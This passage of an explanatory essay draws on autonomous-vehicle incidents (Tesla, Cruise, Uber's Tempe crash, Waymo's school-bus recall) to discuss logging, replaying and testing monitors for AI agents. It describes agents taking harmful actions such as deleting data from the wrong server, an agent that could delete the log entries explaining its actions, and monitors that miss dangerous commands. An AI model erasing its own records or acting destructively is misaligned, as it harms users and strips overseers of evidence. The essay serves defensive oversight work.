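By a rough calculation from the published percentages, removing every report that came from telemetry leaves about 415 from Tesla and 330 from everyone else, so Tesla's share falls from 85% to about 56%. The drop suggests that telemetry explains much of the difference but not all of it, although 56% is not an estimate of Tesla's share without telemetry, because Tesla would have heard about some of the removed crashes in other ways. The rest of the difference could come from more cars, more driving with the system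 on, or a higher crash rate. To separate these, researchers would need the miles driven with each system on, which the NTSB asked NHTSA in 2017 to make manufacturers report.

The same problem would affect any comparison of companies that run agents. Suppose one company keeps every tool log and finds 80 of the 100 harmful actions its agents take. Another relies on complaints and learns of only 10 of its agents' 200 harmful actions. The first company would report eight times as many incidents, although its agents took half as many harmful actions. A regulator that ranked companies by the number of reports would give them a reason to stop looking for harmful actions.

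### What Cruise didn't say about the dragging

A company can also record an incident well but fail to pass on the information. By the morning after the San Francisco crash, Cruise's leaders knew that its robotaxi had dragged the pedestrian. More than 100 employees knew before the company briefed NHTSA, California's Department of Motor Vehicles and the mayor's office that day. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what happened at those meetings. The firm interviewed 88 employees and contractors and reviewed over 200,000 documents.

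Cruise's staff had planned to play a 45-second video of the crash and let it "speak for itself", assuming that officials would notice the dragging and ask about it. In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video clearly or in full, and nobody from Cruise told them what it showed. The company also didn't correct its first press statement, because its leaders were preoccupied with making clear that the Nissan's driver had caused the crash.

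Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise had meant to mislead anyone. Cruise paid for the review, so this finding deserves more caution than the findings against Cruise. Regardless of its intent, Cruise lost its driverless permits three weeks after the crash.

A company whose agent has deleted a customer's data could make the same mistake by sending the customer a 400-page transcript. An incident report should open by stating what the agent did, what harm followed and what remains unknown, with the log attached as evidence.

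### What to put in an agent's log

The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require four kinds of data from every new car with Level 2 capability: whether each system was available, when the driver turned it on or tried to but couldn't, what alerts the driver received, and any system faults. NHTSA had planned to propose such rules but dropped the plan in 2025.

Those four items cover the state of the system and its warnings. The Tempe timeline is especially useful because it also includes what the sensors detected, how the software interpreted it, and what the software planned to do. A specification for an agent's log can combine the two lists.

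| Field | What to record at each step | Staging-server example, step 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions | The model, its instructions, the tools, the monitor and its thresholds | Monitor set to fire at the third change |
| Inputs as seen | The text that reached the model, after any shortening or summary | An order that arrived a minute ago |
| Output | The agent's notes and any written reasoning | Server changes from "staging" to "production" |
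| Signals | Every reading, including those below the threshold | Count rises from 2 to 3 |
| Alarms | Each alarm raised, delayed or withheld, and the reason | Alarm raised, deletions blocked |
| Actions | The command requested, whether it ran, and what it changed | A query that changed nothing |
| Approvals | What the person saw, the options, the answer and the time taken | None requested |
| Availability and faults | Which monitors and tools were working, and which requests they refused | All working |

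The version field lets a developer find out which update introduced a fault. "Inputs as seen" means the text the model received. If a tool returned 2,600 accounts and the agent's software passed on only the first 1,000, the log should record both numbers.

A log should include alarms that the system detected but did not sound. Uber's software recorded when it detected an emergency and began to withhold braking. If it had recorded only the alert that followed, investigators would have dated the detection to 0.2 seconds before impact instead of 1.2. They might then have blamed slow detection for a delay that engineers had chosen.

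An agent's log needs separate entries for requested actions and completed actions. In the Tempe crash, a slight communication delay made it unclear whether the car had begun to slow before the operator took the wheel. Similarly, if an agent's log contains only the command to send a payment, engineers may not be able to tell whether the payment went through.

The software should write each log entry before the command runs, and store it on a machine the agent can't change. Otherwise, an agent that deletes a storage volume could also delete the log entries that explain why. Someone other than the supplier should also be able to read the log, so that a customer isn't in the same position as the police in Philadelphia.

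To save space, the software can store each new piece of text once and list which pieces the model could see at each step, instead of storing the whole context again every time. A run of 100 steps that each add 1,000 tokens then takes well under a megabyte. Privacy is a harder problem than storage. A complete log of the staging-server task would contain live payment keys, so the software should replace each secret with a label that shows its type, and restrict who can read the rest.

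### What a replay can reproduce

With a complete log, a developer can run a new monitor on old trajectories and find the step at which it would have raised an alarm. A monitor made of ordinary code will give the same result every time, but one that uses a language model may not, so the developer should run it perhaps 20 times on each trajectory and report how often the alarm came early enough.

Replaying the agent itself is less reliable. The model's output is partly random, and the supplier may have updated or withdrawn the model. Even with the randomness turned off, small differences in how the hardware processes a request can change the output. Once the agent does something new, the recorded tool results no longer apply. If it looks up db-04 in the server list during the replay but didn't in the original run, the log contains no result for that lookup. The developer then needs a copy of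 the environment as it was at that step, or simulated tools that can respond to new requests.

Driving software has the same limitation. If the revised software brakes early, the car is no longer where it was when the sensors recorded the scene, so engineers have to simulate it. The simulation still contains assumptions about how people behave, because a pedestrian who sees a car slow down may walk differently from one who doesn't.

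A single successful rerun is weak evidence that a fix worked. If an agent fails a task 10% of the time, it will pass ten reruns in a row about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰) even without a fix. It takes 29 consecutive passes to bring that chance below 5%.

### Testing a monitor before relying on it

A developer can test a monitor on injected faults, past incidents and held-out failures (real failures that nobody used to design the monitor or set its threshold), but each of these tests has a different weakness.

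Injected faults are plentiful, and the developer knows exactly when each begins, but they are often easier to detect than real failures. When Chen, Cheng and colleagues tested their label-checking monitor, about 1% of its reports were wrong on injected errors, compared with about 8% on a real detector's output. Dubey's monitor for agents also did much worse on real runs than on injected faults.

Past incidents are real test cases, but there are few of them and the team already knows how they ended. For example, when Uber simulated the Tempe crash, its revised software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact. According to the NTSB, Uber's engineers had by then changed the software to treat crossing mid-block as a possible goal for pedestrians. The crash had exposed the need for that change, so it would have been alarming if the new version had failed.

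The test also had only one case, so if the new software recognised such pedestrians half the time, it would have had an even chance of passing. Volvo's simulation of its own brakes varied the pedestrian's speed and angle. Uber could have gone further, because its operators routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks and its cars continually recorded what their cameras saw. It could have tested the software on many recorded crossings that were not used in the redesign. The NTSB's report includes no such test.

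Failures held out from a monitor's design are the best guide to how it will perform. If a developer looks at the results, adjusts the threshold and tests again on the same failures, they are no longer held out. Failures from the same task should all go in either the design set or the test set. Otherwise the monitor may only be recognising a task from the design set.

The results should include misses, false alarms and lead time. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm in 30 of 40 held-out failures, but in 12 of them the alarm comes after the harmful command has run. The monitor catches 18 failures in time, or 45%, whereas ignoring timing would give 75%. With only 40 cases, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 62%. False alarms need a separate test on ordinary work. In the staging-server example, the improved check fired in 5 of 300 successful tasks, which is consistent with a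 false-alarm rate of about 0.5% to 4%.

Few published tests of agent monitors report all three measures. Kumar and colleagues reported them for desktop tasks, but Anthropic gave no false-alarm rate for its test with planted commands. Developers also can't choose a monitor by comparing miss rates from different tests. Claude Code missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test and 81% of the harmful actions in the outside test. Testing every candidate on a few dozen failures from the developer's own agents, and scoring the results the same way, would be more useful.

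### Waymo's school-bus fix

Passing a test before release doesn't establish that a fix works in use, as Waymo's school-bus recall shows. Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, such as public and school buses. In August 2025, the company released software that changed how the cars predict what others on the road will do. According to Waymo's recall filing, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the new predictions sometimes caused a car that had stopped for a school bus to classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

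| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo deploys the new software widely |
| 22 September | First known case: a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then passes it |
| October | Waymo investigates a rise in such cases and finds the cause |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo updates all affected cars |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall |
| 12 and 14 January 2026 | Waymo cars pass two more school buses in Austin |
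| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the remedy was adequate |

The school-bus rule and the feature for priority vehicles both existed before a change to another part of the software made them conflict. Developers of agents should expect similar conflicts when they replace a model or edit its instructions, and should rerun every safety test after each change, including tests of behaviour they didn't mean to alter.

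Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed its updated cars did better than human drivers around school buses. Austin's school district had counted 19 violations in the school year by the time it wrote to the company again, five of them after a 5 November letter in which Waymo assured the district that updates were in place. Those five are weak evidence against the fix, because the rollout began on the day of the letter and took 12 days, so some of the cars may still have had the old software.

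The later incidents are better evidence that a problem remained. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that the district's count had reached 24 by mid-January. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Claims Journal, reports that NHTSA found most of the incidents it reviewed happened after Waymo said the remedy was complete.

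Waymo's cars went on passing school buses after the update, but the update may still have completely fixed the cause it was designed to fix. It was meant to stop the cars from putting the flow of traffic ahead of staying still for a school bus. On 12 January, a car drove on for a different reason, which the update did not address: a remote worker had given it a wrong answer. A third possible cause is that the cars had trouble recognising the buses' signals. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that Waymo collected data on the district's buses in December, after the update, apparently to help its cars do this.

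A developer should therefore judge a fix by whether it prevents the harm, not by whether it removes the cause that engineers found. In the staging-server example, the developer should test whether agents still delete data from the wrong server for any reason. Testing only whether the agent still confuses db-04 with a staging server would miss deletions that have other causes.

NHTSA's statement that most incidents came after the fix is also hard to interpret without knowing how much driving took place before and after it. If a fleet illegally passed 20 buses in the 9 weeks before a fix and 30 in the 40 weeks after it, most of the incidents would have come after the fix, even though the weekly rate fell by two thirds. The actual numbers are not public. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), an unsigned blog post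 based on the agency's filing, NHTSA marked the totals as confidential.

Waymo replied that it has had no citations since March. That is encouraging, but schools close for the summer, and violations are cited only if someone records them. Koopman notes that most reports come from Austin because its school buses carry enforcement cameras. School Transportation News reports that the district fitted them to all 519 of its buses in 2024. In Atlanta, which recorded six violations, reports depended on people noticing the cars. Cities without cameras could have had as many violations that nobody noticed or reported.

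Koopman roughly estimated that Waymo's record around school buses was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers, while Waymo believed its updated cars did better than humans. Counting how many stopped school buses the cars encountered, and how many they passed, would help settle the disagreement. Waymo can probably count both, since its own monitoring found the first case even though nobody issued a citation for it.

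### How long to wait before calling it fixed

The rarer a failure was, the more clean cases a developer needs to confirm that a fix worked. Suppose agents at the company in the staging-server example tried to delete data from the wrong server in 6 of 2,000 deletion tasks, or 0.3%. After a fix, the company sees no such attempts in 500 deletion tasks. If the fix had done nothing, the chance of seeing none would still be 0.997⁵⁰⁰ = 22%. The company would need about 1,000 clean tasks to bring that chance below 5%.

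If a failure hasn't happened in n independent cases, its true rate is probably below about 3 ÷ n. So 1,000 clean tasks make a rate above 0.3% unlikely, but they can't rule out a rate of 0.1%. If the company's agents do only ten deletion tasks a week, collecting 1,000 cases would take almost two years, so simulated tasks would have to supply most of the evidence. The cases must also resemble the ones that failed, because a thousand deletions of temporary files would reveal little about whether an agent still confuses one server with another.

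The company can restrict the agents' permissions while it waits to confirm that a fix worked. In a separate 2026 recall, Waymo addressed a defect that let its cars enter closed construction zones on freeways and keep driving at speed. NHTSA wrote that Waymo restricted freeway driving while it was still developing the remedy. In Austin, however, Waymo refused the school district's request to stop operating during school pick-up and drop-off hours. A developer can take the more cautious course by requiring a person to approve every deletion until enough clean cases have accumulated. The approval requests also record what the agent would have done without that check.

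### Which failures nobody investigates

New laws will require developers to report some AI failures to governments. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours. California's definition centres on deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so an agent's deletion of a car-rental firm's database would probably not qualify. The reporting duty falls on model developers, who may not learn what happened inside a customer's systems, just as Ford didn't know that its cars had crashed.

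Even a complete set of incident reports would give a skewed picture, because it would contain only failures. Suppose engineers study 50 harmful runs and find that the agent repeated a failed command in 40 of them, or 80%. If it also did so in 78% of ordinary runs, repetition would be a poor warning sign, but the engineers couldn't discover this from the incident reports alone. Similarly, the NTSB's Tempe report doesn't include how often the labels of harmless objects changed.

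Whether a failure is investigated also depends on how serious and visible it was. Federal investigators examined the Tempe crash because a woman died, but a car that misjudged a pedestrian's path in the same way and missed her would probably have attracted no attention. Similarly, an agent that deletes the wrong folder draws attention quickly if someone needs the folder that day, but the mistake may go unnoticed if nobody opens the folder for a year. The two runs could be identical up to the deletion and equally useful for designing a monitor.

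A company can find some of the failures that raised no alarm and drew no complaint by having people review a random sample of all runs each month. If one run in 200 contains a harmful action that nobody noticed, a sample of 300 has a 78% chance of including at least one. The sample also gives engineers the ordinary runs they need to measure false alarms.
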